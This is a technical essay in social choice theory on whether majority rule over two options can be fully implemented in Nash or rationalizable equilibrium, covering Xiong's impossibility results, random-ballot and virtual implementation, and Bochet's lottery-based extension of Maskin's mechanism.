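| Votes of 1, 2 and 3 | Majority voting | Voter 1 can overturn *aaa* | Voter 1 can also overturn *bbb* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aaa* | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *aab* | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *aba* | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *baa* | *a* | *b* | *b* |
| *abb* | *b* | *b* | *a* |
| *bab* | *b* | *b* | *b* |
| *bba* | *b* | *b* | *b* |
| *bbb* | *b* | *b* | *b* |

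Majority rule would require more than one such person. Any p + 1 of the 2p + 1 voters might be the ones who prefer *b*, and at least one of them must then be able to overturn a unanimous vote for *a*. So at least p + 1 voters need this power. Likewise, at least p + 1 voters need the power to overturn a unanimous vote for *b*. But by step 3, two different people cannot hold the two powers.

Xiong notes that the same impossibility proof works when voters are unsure of one another's preferences. The impossibility also holds if voters may randomise. If a mechanism led to the prescribed option in every mixed equilibrium, any combination of messages that voters might draw in one of them would itself be an equilibrium without randomising. Voters who like the result have no reason to deviate, and those who dislike it must be unable to change it, or they would have deviated from the mixed equilibrium.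 The original proof therefore applies.

### The ballot or the prediction

Most theorists would attribute the impossibility to Nash equilibrium, which they consider too weak a prediction here. A truthful vote is safe in any voting mechanism, because if a voter can make *a* win with some message, she can do it by voting for *a*. The impossibility therefore disappears once theorists exclude weakly dominated messages, as a review of *Designing referenda* points out. Kirneva and Nuñez call this approach sound but observe that it implies nobody ever abstains.

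Xiong blames the ballot instead, since it takes strong assumptions to predict that people will vote truthfully. A designer who assumes only that voters are rational can rule out very little. She can rule out more if their rationality is common knowledge, and still more if they predict one another's messages correctly, as in a Nash equilibrium. To rule out every best reply except a truthful vote, she must assume something further. On this view, the impossibility comes from two features of the mechanism, that it always selects one of the two options for certain and that it satisfies voting monotonicity. Xiong reports examples that avoid the impossibility by dropping either feature. Maskin's mechanism is one, since asking for *a* can set off a contest that *b* wins.

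The logic is sound, but the low turnout that Xiong cites as evidence does not quite fit the theorem, which also covers ballots on which nobody can abstain. With those ballots, the bad equilibria require majority voters to vote for the option they like less. If voters sometimes abstained but never voted against their own preference, the designer could make voting compulsory, and ordinary majority voting would implement majority rule. The impossibility therefore depends on people being willing to vote against their own preference when they think their vote makes no difference.

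Xiong also suggests that citizens should perhaps elect a "dictator", such as a president, instead of voting on the issues themselves. But an election with two candidates is itself a vote between two options, so it has the same unwanted equilibria.

### Adding lotteries to the ballot

A *stochastic voting mechanism* may assign a lottery to some combinations of messages. The lottery can be a draw with known odds or any other procedure whose result the voters consider uncertain, including a second referendum. Voting monotonicity now applies only where an option wins for certain, so the designer can choose any odds for the lotteries.

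Xiong's theorem for these mechanisms assumes *uncertainty in swing voters*. A *swing voter* is someone who prefers *a* at some possible profile and *b* at another. The assumption is that knowing one voter's preference never reveals the preference of a different voter who is a swing voter. It concerns only which profiles are possible, so a married couple who nearly always agree do not violate it as long as they might disagree. Under this assumption, a stochastic voting mechanism can fully implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule is dictatorial.

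Suppose the mechanism holds a lottery whenever five people vote four to one. This removes the bad equilibrium where all five vote for *b* even though most prefer *a*. But now suppose that voter 1 prefers *a* and the other four prefer *b*, so the mechanism should choose *b*. Option *b* can win for certain only if all five vote for it, because voting monotonicity does not allow a certain win with three votes and a lottery with four. If all five do vote for *b*, voter 1 will switch to *a* to get the lottery, so no equilibrium elects *b* for certain. The designer would like to hold a lottery only when the lone vote for *a* comes from a majority voter breaking up a false consensus, but a minority voter who disagrees with the rest casts the same ballot.

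Other ways of placing the lotteries fail too. Suppose that a stochastic voting mechanism implements majority rule for three voters and that all eight profiles are possible. When only voter 3 prefers *b*, some equilibrium elects *a* for certain. This is the worst outcome for voter 3, so none of her messages can give *b* any chance; otherwise she would send one that did. If voters 1 and 2 switch to plain votes for *a*, then by voting monotonicity *a* still wins for certain, whatever voter 3 does.

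The same argument applies to voters 1 and 2, since each could be the only one who prefers *b*. So if all three vote for *a*, no single voter can change the result or even bring about a lottery. Everyone voting for *a* is therefore an equilibrium at every profile, including when all three prefer *b*. The same argument holds for any larger odd number of voters.

For social choice rules in general, Xiong first proves that some voter's preference for *a* is enough for the rule to prescribe *a*, and some voter's preference for *b* is enough for it to prescribe *b*. If these were different voters, uncertainty in swing voters would allow a profile in which the first prefers *a* and the second prefers *b*, and the rule would have to prescribe both options. So they must be the same voter, who is a dictator.

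### When a second referendum can help

Xiong's interest in second referendums came from a petition to the British parliament before the Brexit vote of 23 June 2016. It asked for another referendum if the winning side had less than 60 per cent on a turnout below 75 per cent. The petition had 22 signatures when the result came out and more than 2.5 million by 25 June.

A second referendum can make a difference if some people's preferences reveal other people's. Suppose that voters 3 and 4 both prefer *a* whenever voter 1 or voter 2 does. Suppose also that if voters 1 and 2 both prefer *b*, so does at least one of voters 3 and 4. With five voters, *a* then has a majority exactly when voter 1 or voter 2 prefers it, whatever voter 5 wants. If every profile of this kind is possible, there is no dictator, but Xiong's general construction gives a mechanism that works:

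- *a* wins if voters 3 and 4 both vote for it and at least one of voters 1 and 2 does too.
- *b* wins if voters 1 and 2 both vote for it and at least one of voters 3 and 4 does too.
- Otherwise there is a second referendum, in which an option needs fewer votes the more it received in the first.

If *a* is the majority option, *b* cannot win in equilibrium, because voter 1 or voter 2 prefers *a* and could force at least a second referendum by voting for *a*. The second referendum cannot take place in equilibrium either. Voters 3 and 4 also prefer *a*, and if all three of these voters voted for *a*, it would win outright. So if the second referendum takes place, one of them must be voting for *b*, and by switching she would either elect *a* or improve its chances in the second referendum. The same reasoning applies when *b* is the majority option.

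The second referendum is thus an off-equilibrium lottery, and here it implements majority rule with plain votes. But the designer has to know beforehand which voters' preferences reveal those of others, and give the voters different powers. This might be possible in a committee with rigid factions, but it would not be in a national electorate.

### What rationality alone can guarantee

In a Nash equilibrium, voters choose best replies to their beliefs about one another, and those beliefs are correct. Xiong, in *Rationalizable Implementation of Social Choice Functions*, considers it too demanding to require correct beliefs, and *rationalizability* drops that requirement. A message is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do that gives weight only to rationalizable messages. A mechanism fully implements a social choice rule in rationalizable messages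 if every combination of such messages leads to the option the rule prescribes.

Ordinary majority voting fails this test. If any of the three voters expects the other two to vote the same way, either vote is a best reply for her. Every vote is therefore rationalizable, and any of the eight combinations in the table might occur.

In the 2016 paper, Xiong also considered *general stochastic mechanisms*, which may have any finite sets of messages and any lotteries, and need not satisfy voting monotonicity or even contain plain votes. He proved that, with two options, such a mechanism can fully implement a rule in rationalizable messages only if the rule is dictatorial. This theorem needs no assumption about which profiles are possible.

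This is because a minority voter has nothing to lose by sending any message. Suppose a mechanism implements majority rule in rationalizable messages, and take a profile at which *a* has a majority and voter 3 prefers *b*. Whatever rationalizable message voter 3 sends, she must expect *a*, her worst outcome, to win. Since this is the best she can do, all her messages are equally good replies to what she expects, so all of them are rationalizable.

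In any combination of messages in the mechanism that leads to *a*, the voters who prefer *a* get their favourite, so their messages are best replies to the rest of the combination. Anything the minority voters send is rationalizable, so all the messages in the combination are rationalizable. The rationalizable combinations are therefore exactly those that lead to *a*, and they are the same at every profile where *a* has a majority. Each voter is in the minority at one of these profiles, so every message of every voter is rationalizable, and every combination in the mechanism leads to *a*. But the same argument for *b* shows that every combination leads to *b*, which is impossible. The argument does not depend on the number of messages, so an integer game would not help.

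Xiong proves the same result for "undominated strategies", meaning messages that are not *strictly* dominated. A message is strictly dominated if some other message is better for the voter whatever the other voters do. The result does not conflict with Jackson's more favourable results, because those also exclude weakly dominated messages.

Implementation is easier with more than two options. Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux, whose work Xiong extends, found that a strict form of Maskin monotonicity is sufficient for rationalizable implementation under two further conditions, one of which is that the rule never prescribes anybody's worst option. With two options, majority rule violates that condition whenever there is a minority. In 1995 Tilman Börgers proved that deterministic finite mechanisms allow only dictatorships, even with more than two options, if unanimous preferences are always possible.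 He asked whether lotteries would change this. Xiong's theorem answers the question for two options. *Börgers's Open Question Resolved* (2025) gives both possibility and impossibility results for stochastic finite mechanisms.

A designer who wants majority rule for two options must therefore rely on voters to predict one another's behaviour, however cleverly she uses lotteries.

### What the designer has to change

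A designer who is willing to rely on Nash equilibrium still has to give up the plain vote. Adding boxes to the ballot is not enough, because Xiong's theorems also cover ballots with extra boxes. The additions help only if every message that supports *a* can sometimes deprive *a* of a certain win. For example, in Kirneva and Nuñez's bloc formation mechanism, voters also nominate one another, and a vote for *a* with the wrong nominations can break up a group that would have elected *a*. Alternatively, the designer can hold the vote in stages, so that voters can respond to what others have done.

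She could also keep the ordinary ballot and accept a small chance that the minority's option wins. Xiong's theorems do not rule this out, because they require the majority's option to win for certain in every equilibrium.

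## Lotteries that are held in equilibrium, and what they cost

A designer who accepts a small chance of the wrong result can keep the ordinary ballot and still give every voter a reason to vote truthfully. With probability 1 − ε, the majority decides. With probability ε, the designer draws one ballot at random, and the option marked on it wins. This *random-ballot rule* includes the lottery in every vote, even when everyone votes truthfully, rather than only when voters fail to reach a settled outcome.

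### What one vote is worth

If k of the n voters vote for *a*, then *a* wins with probability

(1 − ε) · M(k) + ε · k/n,

where M(k) is 1 if k is at least p + 1 and 0 otherwise. An extra vote for *a* never lowers the first term and always raises the second by ε/n. Someone who prefers *a* therefore does strictly better by voting for it, whatever the others do. In an ordinary majority vote truthful voting is only weakly dominant, and the bad equilibria depend on that.

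With five voters and ε = 0.05, each vote adds at least one percentage point to its option's chance of winning. The table gives the probability that *a* wins. In the last column, ε = 1, so the drawn ballot always determines the winner.

| Votes for *a* | Ordinary majority vote | ε = 0.05 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 60% |
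| 4 | 100% | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All five voting for *b* is no longer an equilibrium, because voter 1 can switch to *a* and give it a 1 per cent chance of winning. The only equilibrium is the truthful one, where *a* gets three votes and wins 98 per cent of the time. Option *b* wins the other 2 per cent of the time, when the designer draws voter 4's or voter 5's ballot.

The voters don't need to know anything about one another. There are no mixed equilibria, because a strictly dominated vote is never a best reply. Unlike in Maskin's mechanism, the minority cannot disrupt the rule, because voters 4 and 5 would only hurt themselves by changing their votes together.

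The rule also discourages abstention if voting is costless. Suppose the designer draws only from the ballots cast, and voters 4 and 5 again vote for *b* while the rest stay at home. If voter 1 votes for *a*, hers is one of three ballots, and *a* wins with probability 0.05/3, or about 1.7 per cent. She therefore gains by voting, as would voter 2 or 3. As long as each option has at least one supporter, everybody votes truthfully in the only equilibrium.

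In a large electorate, however, the incentive is tiny. With a million voters and ε = 0.05, someone who would pay $10,000 to get *a* instead of *b* gains a twentieth of a cent by voting for *a*. She will stay home if voting costs her more than that. The rule then relies on an incentive about as weak as a slight distaste for insincere voting, and even without a lottery, that distaste would remove the equilibrium where everyone votes for *b*.

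Raising ε increases the value of each vote and the probability of a mistake in the same proportion. If m of the n voters are in the minority, their option wins with probability εm/n, which is m times the guaranteed value of a single vote. For each vote to be worth one percentage point among 51 voters, ε would have to be 0.51, and the minority in a 26–25 vote would then win a quarter of the time.

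No other rule based on vote totals can give voters as strong an incentive as the random-ballot rule and make the majority's option more likely to win. Suppose each vote must raise its option's probability of winning by at least δ, however the others vote. Then *a* can win with probability at most 1 when it has all n votes, at most 1 − δ when it has n − 1, and at most 1 − pδ when it has a bare majority. The random-ballot rule reaches this limit. Wolitzky (2009), in *Fully sincere voting*, observes that no deterministic rule can give every voter a strict incentive to vote for what she prefers in every contingency. With five voters and two options, there are six possible totals but only two outcomes without a lottery, so changing one vote sometimes leaves the outcome the same.

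### Virtual implementation

Economists call the general approach *virtual implementation*. The mechanism's equilibrium outcomes are lotteries very close to what the social choice rule prescribes. A rule is virtually implementable in Nash equilibrium if, for every margin of error above zero, some mechanism fully implements another rule that stays within that margin of the original rule at every preference profile. Majority rule is virtually implementable because the designer can make ε as small as she likes.

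Maskin and Sjostrom credit the idea to Matsushima (1988) and to Sen and Abreu's *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium* (1991). Sen and Abreu's main theorem is that, with at least three voters and mild restrictions on preferences, every social choice rule is virtually implementable, whether or not it satisfies Maskin monotonicity. With two voters, some rules are not virtually implementable, and Sen and Abreu characterise those that are.

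The theorem even covers minority rule, which prescribes whichever option fewer people prefer. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer *a* and the other two prefer *b*, so minority rule prescribes *b*. If voter 1 switches to *b*, the rule prescribes *a*, even though *b* has only gained support. This violates monotonicity, so no mechanism fully implements minority rule exactly. If everyone keeps reporting the old preferences, *b* still wins for certain, and voter 1, who now prefers *b*, has no reason to change their report.

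Now suppose the rule prescribes *b* with probability 98 per cent and *a* with probability 2 per cent at the old profile. When voter 1 preferred *a*, she ranked this lottery above one with only a 1 per cent chance of *a*. Once she prefers *b*, her ranking reverses. Because the rule gives *a* a small chance, she can ask for the lottery with the 1 per cent chance if the others still report the old preferences. The designer can safely grant it, because according to the reports she would only be hurting herself.

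Maskin and Sjostrom give a short general proof along these lines. They first replace each prescribed outcome with a nearby lottery that gives every option some chance. If voters maximise expected utility, a voter's indifference surfaces in the space of lotteries are flat, and they tilt or reverse direction when her preferences change. Each of these lotteries therefore has another close to it that she used to rank lower and now ranks higher, which makes the adjusted rule monotonic. The rule also satisfies no-veto power, because each voter would always prefer a little more weight on her top option and so has no favourite among these lotteries. By Maskin's theorem, the adjusted rule can then be implemented in Nash equilibrium. Maskin and Sjostrom add that the original mechanisms are better behaved than the canonical one used in this proof.

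The theorem assumes that no voter is indifferent among all the options. With only two options, this excludes every indifferent voter. Relative majority rule still cannot be implemented, because no lottery between *a* and *b* gives an indifferent voter a reason to object.

Accepting small errors also helps to avoid integer games and deal with mixed equilibria. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, criticised earlier work for relying on integer games, or on modulo games that arbitrarily excluded mixed strategies. They assumed instead that voters avoid dominated messages, then any messages that become dominated once those are removed, and so on. With three or more voters, this is enough to virtually implement any single-valued rule. Jain and Lombardi (2023), in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, obtained a similar result for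 finite mechanisms with more than three voters. Their result covers mixed equilibria but requires a restriction on preferences that they call quasi-transferability. For majority rule with two options, the random ballot needs only one round of elimination.

### Carrying out the wrong result

The designer must sometimes impose an outcome that she and most of the voters know to be wrong. Suppose *a* wins by three to two in the five-voter example. Everyone knows that the count is accurate, because nobody had a reason to vote insincerely, but the designer draws voter 4's ballot and announces *b*. The majority will want to vote again, and a designer who cares about majority rule has good reason to let them. But if the voters expect her to give in, the draw no longer affects how they vote, and it is again an equilibrium for everyone to vote for *b*. A committee that made a hundred such decisions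 a year would face this problem about twice.

The usual reply is that the designer can make the probability of a mistake as small as she likes. With ε = 0.0001, *b* would win only one in 25,000 of these three-to-two votes. But a vote would then be guaranteed to add only 0.002 percentage points to its option's chances. Equilibrium theory assumes that any gain is enough to motivate a voter, so the reply is valid within the theory, though the theory becomes less convincing as a prediction of how people will vote as the probability of a mistake shrinks.

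She might also restrict which options can win by chance. The general theorem allows lotteries that include every option, even one that everybody likes least. *Virtual Nash implementation with admissible supports* (2010) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for virtual implementation when only certain options may appear in the equilibrium lotteries. It also examines the case where those options must be efficient, meaning that no other option is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Requiring efficiency is an improvement when there are many options, but it doesn't help a divided electorate choosing between two, because both *a* and *b* are then efficient. If the voters are unanimous, the random ballot already gives the other option no chance.

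One can also argue that the outcome is not so bad. Wolitzky argues that randomising is far more acceptable in collective choice than in individual choice, and gives the example of two people who want to eat at different restaurants and toss a coin. By that standard, giving two fifths of the committee a 2 per cent chance of winning is not very objectionable. The argument is weaker for an irreversible treaty than for a choice of restaurant. It also changes the goal, because someone who thinks the minority deserves a chance of winning does not want majority rule.

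### How much to leave to chance

When ε is 1, the random-ballot rule becomes *random dictatorship*. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes it as putting all the ballots in a hat and drawing one, and lists it among "unattractive examples" of strategy-proof schemes. In the five-voter example, random dictatorship elects the minority's option 40 per cent of the time.

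Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof scheme based on voters' rankings is a probability mixture of schemes in which only one voter's ballot matters and schemes in which only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the scheme is efficient, meaning that it never selects an option everybody ranks below another, it must be a mixture of dictatorships. With two options, majority voting is a scheme of the second kind, so the designer can give it nearly all the weight and leave only ε for the random ballot. With three or more, she cannot do this without giving up strategy-proofness or efficiency.

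Random dictatorship can also miss a compromise. Suppose one voter ranks *a* first, *c* second and *b* last, while another ranks *b* first, *c* second and *a* last. The draw gives *a* and *b* equal chances, although both voters may prefer getting *c* for certain. Kirneva and Nuñez cite Börgers and Smith (2014) for the result that simultaneous mechanisms can make some voters better off than random dictatorship does, and none worse off. When *a* and *b* are the only options and the voters disagree, no such improvement exists, because any change in the odds makes someone worse off.

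Laslier and Weibull (2013) used much less randomness for juries, whose members share a goal but have different information. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Each of five jurors receives a private signal, which points to guilt with probability 90 per cent if the defendant is guilty and 40 per cent if not. A juror whose signal points to guilt thinks the defendant is 69 per cent likely to be guilty. But her vote matters only if the other four split two to two. If they vote according to their signals, such a split is much more common when the defendant is innocent. Given the split and her own signal, the probability of guilt is only 24 per cent, so she votes to acquit.

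Laslier and Weibull's remedy is to give each juror a small chance of deciding alone, through a random draw of one ballot. Being drawn tells a juror nothing about the others' signals, so in that case she wants her ballot to follow her own signal. In this example, sincere voting by five jurors is an equilibrium only if the probability of a draw is at least 49 per cent, which would be drastic for an actual jury. The minimum is 46 per cent with 101 jurors, but less than one in ten million with 1,001, because the other jurors then very rarely split evenly. Laslier and Weibull let the probability shrink as the population grows, while keeping it large enough to make sincere voting the unique equilibrium.

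Núñez and Pivato, in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, extend this approach to almost any voting rule with three or more options. With a small probability q, the designer ignores the usual count, picks a voter and a pair of options at random, and selects whichever of the two that voter ranked higher. The designer draws a pair because choosing the voter's favourite would give voters no reason to rank the other options honestly. Núñez and Pivato do not assume that voters predict one another correctly or even share the same beliefs.

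Núñez and Pivato assume that voters consider near-ties very unlikely. With N voters, each has a q/N chance of being checked, so a voter's expected loss from lying is proportional to q/N. Lying can help her only if the ordinary count is nearly tied. So q can fall towards zero as the electorate grows only if the probability she assigns to a near-tie falls faster than 1/N. This holds if voters expect a lead that grows in proportion to the electorate. It fails if they treat the other ballots as independent random draws that favour no option, though Núñez and Pivato dismiss that as an implausible picture of a real society. Voters who expect a very close race are more plausible, however, and they have the most reason to vote strategically. For majority rule with two options, the assumption is unnecessary because nobody gains by lying even in a tie.

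Núñez and Pivato compare their random checks to tax audits, which deter evasion even when they are rare. The comparison explains the incentive well but understates the harm a check can do. Checking an honest voter from the minority can give the whole electorate the wrong outcome, whereas auditing an honest taxpayer doesn't change anyone else's taxes.

### Exact implementation

Kirneva and Nuñez see their mechanism as similar in spirit to Laslier and Weibull's but "without randomization in equilibrium". Ruling out that randomization restricts the incentives the designer can offer. Under the random-ballot rule, voters 4 and 5 always have a reason to vote for *b*, and each adds one percentage point to the chance of a wrong result, for a total of 2 per cent. Under exact implementation, *a* must win for certain, so in equilibrium voters 4 and 5 can have no message that gives *b* any chance. As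 Bochet points out, Maskin monotonicity therefore remains necessary even if the designer may use lotteries off the equilibrium path.

In exchange, the error rate no longer depends on the size of the lottery. With the random ballot, a stronger incentive means more wrong decisions. An even draw between *a* and *b* that never takes place in equilibrium causes no wrong decisions, and it can offer voter 1 a gain of fifty percentage points instead of one.

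## What a lottery off the equilibrium path adds

In Maskin's theorem, monotonicity is sufficient for full implementation only together with no-veto power. Bochet and, independently, Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, found that lotteries make no-veto power unnecessary. With at least three voters and mild assumptions about preferences, a mechanism that uses lotteries only out of equilibrium can fully implement a social choice rule if and only if the rule is Maskin monotonic. Majority rule with two options satisfies both of Maskin's conditions, so it was already implementable without lotteries. With three or more options, lotteries make more rules implementable, but fewer than one might expect.

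### What the theorem assumes

Bochet's main version assumes that no voter is indifferent between two options, and that voters compare lotteries by stochastic dominance, as Kirneva and Nuñez also assume. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how much anyone dislikes risk.

Some ties would make the mechanism fail. If every voter ranks *a* and *b* joint first, nobody has a reason to deviate from an equilibrium that leads to a draw between them. Bochet rules this out with *top strict difference*, which requires that whenever at least n − 1 voters rank an option first, possibly tied with others, at least two voters rank it first alone. Bochet says that Benoît and Ok handle the same problem with a weaker restriction, *top coincidence*, but also require *unanimity*, meaning that the rule prescribes any option that everyone ranks first.

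| Result | Restriction on preferences | What the rule needs besides monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Maskin | none | no-veto power |
| Bochet, main theorem | no ties | nothing |
| Bochet, extension | top strict difference | nothing |
| Benoît and Ok | top coincidence | unanimity |

Top strict difference allows many profiles with indifferent voters. The earlier case, in which voters 4 and 5 prefer *b* and the other three are indifferent, satisfies it because two voters rank *b* alone at the top. Relative majority rule still cannot be implemented there, because it is not monotonic.

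Benoît and Ok prove a parallel result for mechanisms that use awards instead of lotteries and give no awards in equilibrium. Out of equilibrium, awards can make voters disagree when they would otherwise be satisfied with the same option, because each wants the award for herself. Their notion of implementation is stricter than Sanver's implementation by awards, which does not require monotonicity.

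### Awkward outcomes

The trouble that no-veto power prevents arises under rule 2 of Maskin's mechanism, where all voters but one agree. Suppose that the rule F prescribes x at R and everyone announces x and R. Voter j can then object and obtain any option in Lⱼ(x, R). Maskin and Sjöström call an option c in this set *awkward* for j if there is another profile R′ at which

- j ranks c at least as high as everything else in Lⱼ(x, R),
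- all the other voters rank c first, and
- F does not prescribe c.

If the true profile is R′ and the others announce x and R, voter j asks for c and gets it. No one then wants to deviate, because voter j can't reach anything better and the others already have their favourite. The mechanism therefore has a bad equilibrium, created by the right to object that was meant to remove such equilibria.

Bochet illustrates this with an example from Maskin with three voters and three options. The rule prescribes *a* if a majority prefers *a* to *b*, and *b* if a majority prefers *b* to *a*. It adds *c* only if all three voters rank *c* first. The rule is monotonic, but it violates no-veto power because it doesn't prescribe *c* when only two of the three voters rank *c* first. The following two profiles, which list each voter's options from best to worst, are enough to produce the problem.

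| Profile | Voter 1 | Voters 2 and 3 | Prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | *b*, *a*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* |
| R′ | *b*, *c*, *a* | *c*, *a*, *b* | *a* |

Let R′ be the true profile, and suppose that voters 2 and 3 announce *a* and R. They misreport the preferences of voter 1, who ranks *c* above *a*. In Maskin's mechanism she can ask for *c*, because L₁(*a*, R) = {*a*, *c*}, and *c* then wins. Voters 2 and 3 now have the option they like best. Voter 1 would prefer *b*, but she can only reach *a* or *c*. These messages form an equilibrium at R′ with outcome *c*, although the rule prescribes only *a*.

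Suppose the designer answers voter 1's request with a lottery that selects *c* with probability ε and *a* with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, voter 1 still gains by objecting, since a 10 per cent chance of *c* is better for her than *a* for certain. But voters 2 and 3 are no longer satisfied, because they want *c* for certain and have only a 10 per cent chance of it. Either of them would rather start the contest under rule 3.

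An awkward outcome has to be the favourite of n − 1 voters. If there are no ties, a lottery over two or more alternatives is never anyone's favourite, because a voter who ranks *c* first would always prefer to move the remaining probability to *c*. The lottery therefore preserves the objector's incentive to object and prevents the objection from becoming an equilibrium.

### Bochet's mechanism

In the full mechanism, each voter announces an option, a preference profile, a second option and a positive whole number. (Bochet's text also allows zero, but with the formula below the second option would then win for certain.) The designer fixes some ε between 0 and 1 and determines the outcome as follows.

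1. If all voters announce the same option x, the same profile R and the same second option, and F prescribes x at R, then x wins.
2. If all voters but j do this, and j announces something else with z as her second option, the designer checks whether z belongs to Lⱼ(x, R). If it does, z wins with probability ε and x with probability 1 − ε. If it does not, x wins for certain.
3. In every other case, the voter who names the highest number k gets her first option with probability k/(k + 1) and her second with probability 1/(k + 1). If she has named the same option twice, the designer draws from all the options with equal probabilities.

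In the three-option example, voter 2 could leave the bad equilibrium by sending a message that matches neither of the others' and names *c* first, *a* second and 99 as her number. If the other two voters named lower numbers, this raises the chance of *c* from 10 to 99 per cent.

A truthful consensus is an equilibrium, as in Maskin's mechanism, because an objector can only shift probability from x to an option she ranks lower. It remains to show that every equilibrium leads to a prescribed option.

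A false consensus breaks down as before, except that the voter who claims a better option now gets it with probability ε instead of for certain. Any positive ε is enough to make the claim worthwhile.

Next, suppose a single dissenter's objection leads to a genuine lottery. Each of the other voters could start the contest under rule 3, name her favourite and her second choice, and choose a number high enough to make the favourite nearly certain. Bochet asks for two options so that the voter can get a lottery that is better for her by stochastic dominance alone. If the remaining probability went to an option she disliked, whether she gained might depend on her attitude to risk.

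When one agent dissents, x may also win for certain, for instance because she asked for something the reported profile does not allow. If this is an equilibrium, all the others must truly rank x first, since otherwise they would start the contest. The dissenter must find x at least as good as every option in her reported lower contour set, since otherwise she would ask for a better one. So x has not fallen in anyone's ranking relative to the reported profile, and by monotonicity F prescribes x at the true profile. Maskin's proof uses no-veto power at this step, but here monotonicity is enough.

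The contest itself has no equilibrium, because whatever number has won, any voter could name a higher one and make her own favourite more likely. This is true even if all the voters agree. If five people all rank *a* first and it has a 99 per cent chance of being chosen, each would rather name a number that raises the chance to 99.9 per cent. Bochet can drop unanimity because of this feature, and notes that without such devices the theorem may hold only for unanimous rules. Majority rule is unanimous, so a designer who wants it gains nothing from a contest that has no equilibrium even when voters agree.

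With two options, the lottery only makes objecting less attractive. In the five-voter example, voter 1 could get *a* for certain without the lottery by objecting to the false consensus on *b*, whereas Bochet's rule gives her *a* with probability ε. Either is enough to make her object.

### When the lottery is needed

Bochet's example shows a defect in Maskin's mechanism, but does not show that the designer needs a lottery. The rule prescribes *a* at both R and R′, so a designer who considered only these two profiles possible could announce *a* without asking anyone.

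The question becomes harder if voters may have any strict rankings, since the designer then has to learn something from them. Danilov (1992), in *Implementation via Nash Equilibria*, gave the condition that settles it. Suppose that F prescribes x at R. An option z in Lᵢ(x, R) is *essential* for voter i if F prescribes z at some profile R\* with

Lᵢ(z, R\*) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, R).

Let Eᵢ(x, R) be the set of these options. The rule is *essentially monotonic* if, whenever F prescribes x at R and Eᵢ(x, R) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, R′) for every voter i, it also prescribes x at R′. The rule can therefore drop x only if x has fallen below an essential option in some voter's ranking. With at least three voters and all strict profiles possible, a deterministic mechanism can fully implement a rule if and only if the rule is essentially monotonic. For a monotonic rule on this domain, the essential options are exactly those that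 are not awkward.

Maskin and Sjöström apply this to the three-option example and find that no lottery is necessary. When voter 1 ranks *b*, *a*, *c*, option *c* is not essential for her, because the rule prescribes *c* only at profiles where she ranks it first. The designer can therefore refuse her request for *c* and leave *a* in place. Refusing it does not make a false consensus on *a* harder to detect, because *a* stops being prescribed only if somebody who preferred *a* to *b* changes her mind. That person would ask for *b*, which is never awkward for her, since the rule prescribes *b* whenever both other voters rank it first.

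A rule that needs lotteries must make the awkward option necessary as evidence. In one example, three voters choose among *a*, *b* and *c*, and the rule always prescribes *b*. It also prescribes *a* if a majority prefers *a* to *c*, and *c* if everyone ranks *c* first. This rule is monotonic, since raising an option in someone's ranking never stops the rule from prescribing it. Three profiles show why it needs lotteries.

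| Profile | Voter 1 | Voters 2 and 3 | Prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | *b*, *a*, *c* | *b*, *a*, *c* | *a* and *b* |
| T | *b*, *c*, *a* | *b*, *c*, *a* | *b* |
| U | *b*, *c*, *a* | *c*, *b*, *a* | *b* |

Suppose that a deterministic mechanism fully implements the rule. At S, some equilibrium leads to *a*. All three voters rank *b* above *a*, so none of them can obtain *b* by changing only her own message in that equilibrium. At T the rule no longer prescribes *a*, so some voter must gain by changing her message. Since she cannot obtain *b*, she must obtain *c*. Let her be voter 1; the argument is the same for the others.

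Suppose voter 1 makes this change when the true profile is U. Then *c* wins, which is the favourite of voters 2 and 3. Voter 1 can reach only *a* and *c*, and prefers *c*. The new messages are therefore an equilibrium at U, but the rule prescribes only *b* there, so no deterministic mechanism can implement it. In Danilov's terms, *c* is the only option that *a* falls below between S and T, and *c* is not essential for any voter at S.

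A lottery solves the problem by making voter 1's change lead to *c* with probability 0.1 and *a* with probability 0.9. At T, she still gains from the change. At U, voters 2 and 3 would not accept a 10 per cent chance of their favourite if they could start a contest for a better chance. Since the rule is monotonic, Bochet's theorem guarantees that the complete mechanism works.

This rule is artificial. At S it permits *a*, although everyone prefers *b*. It also treats the three options differently, as it must. Maskin and Sjöström report a theorem of Moulin's that, with at least three voters and all strict profiles possible, a deterministic mechanism can implement a *neutral* rule, one that treats all options alike, if and only if the rule is monotonic. So in this setting lotteries are never needed to implement a neutral rule, however many options there are.

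With two options, strict preferences and at least three voters, lotteries are never necessary, whether or not the rule is neutral. If Lᵢ(*a*, R) contains *b*, it contains both options, so the inclusion in Danilov's definition holds automatically, and *b* is essential as long as the rule prescribes it at some profile. If the rule never prescribes *b*, it always prescribes *a* and is trivial to implement. Essential monotonicity and Maskin monotonicity are therefore the same condition. This covers majority rule and rules such as adopting a reform only if two thirds of the voters favour it, or only if a particular voter agrees.

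### What lotteries leave unchanged

Monotonicity remains necessary for implementation in equilibria where nobody randomises. The earlier argument still applies because Bochet requires the mechanism to work for every way of comparing lotteries that is consistent with the voters' rankings, even if a voter would accept almost any risk for a small chance of something better. In an equilibrium that leads to x, each voter can therefore reach only lotteries among options that she ranks no higher than x.

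The requirement that only rankings matter is a real restriction once there are three options. Someone who ranks *b* first, *a* second and *c* last might refuse an even draw between *b* and *c* because she likes *a* almost as much as *b*. She would accept the draw if she liked *a* only slightly more than *c*, even though her ranking would be the same. A designer willing to use information about how strongly voters prefer one option to another can offer such draws as objections. *Nash implementation by stochastic mechanisms* (Xiong, 2022) takes this approach. It assumes that voters maximise expected utility, and its monotonicity condition refers to the lotteries that a voter likes no better than the prescribed option, not just to the options themselves.

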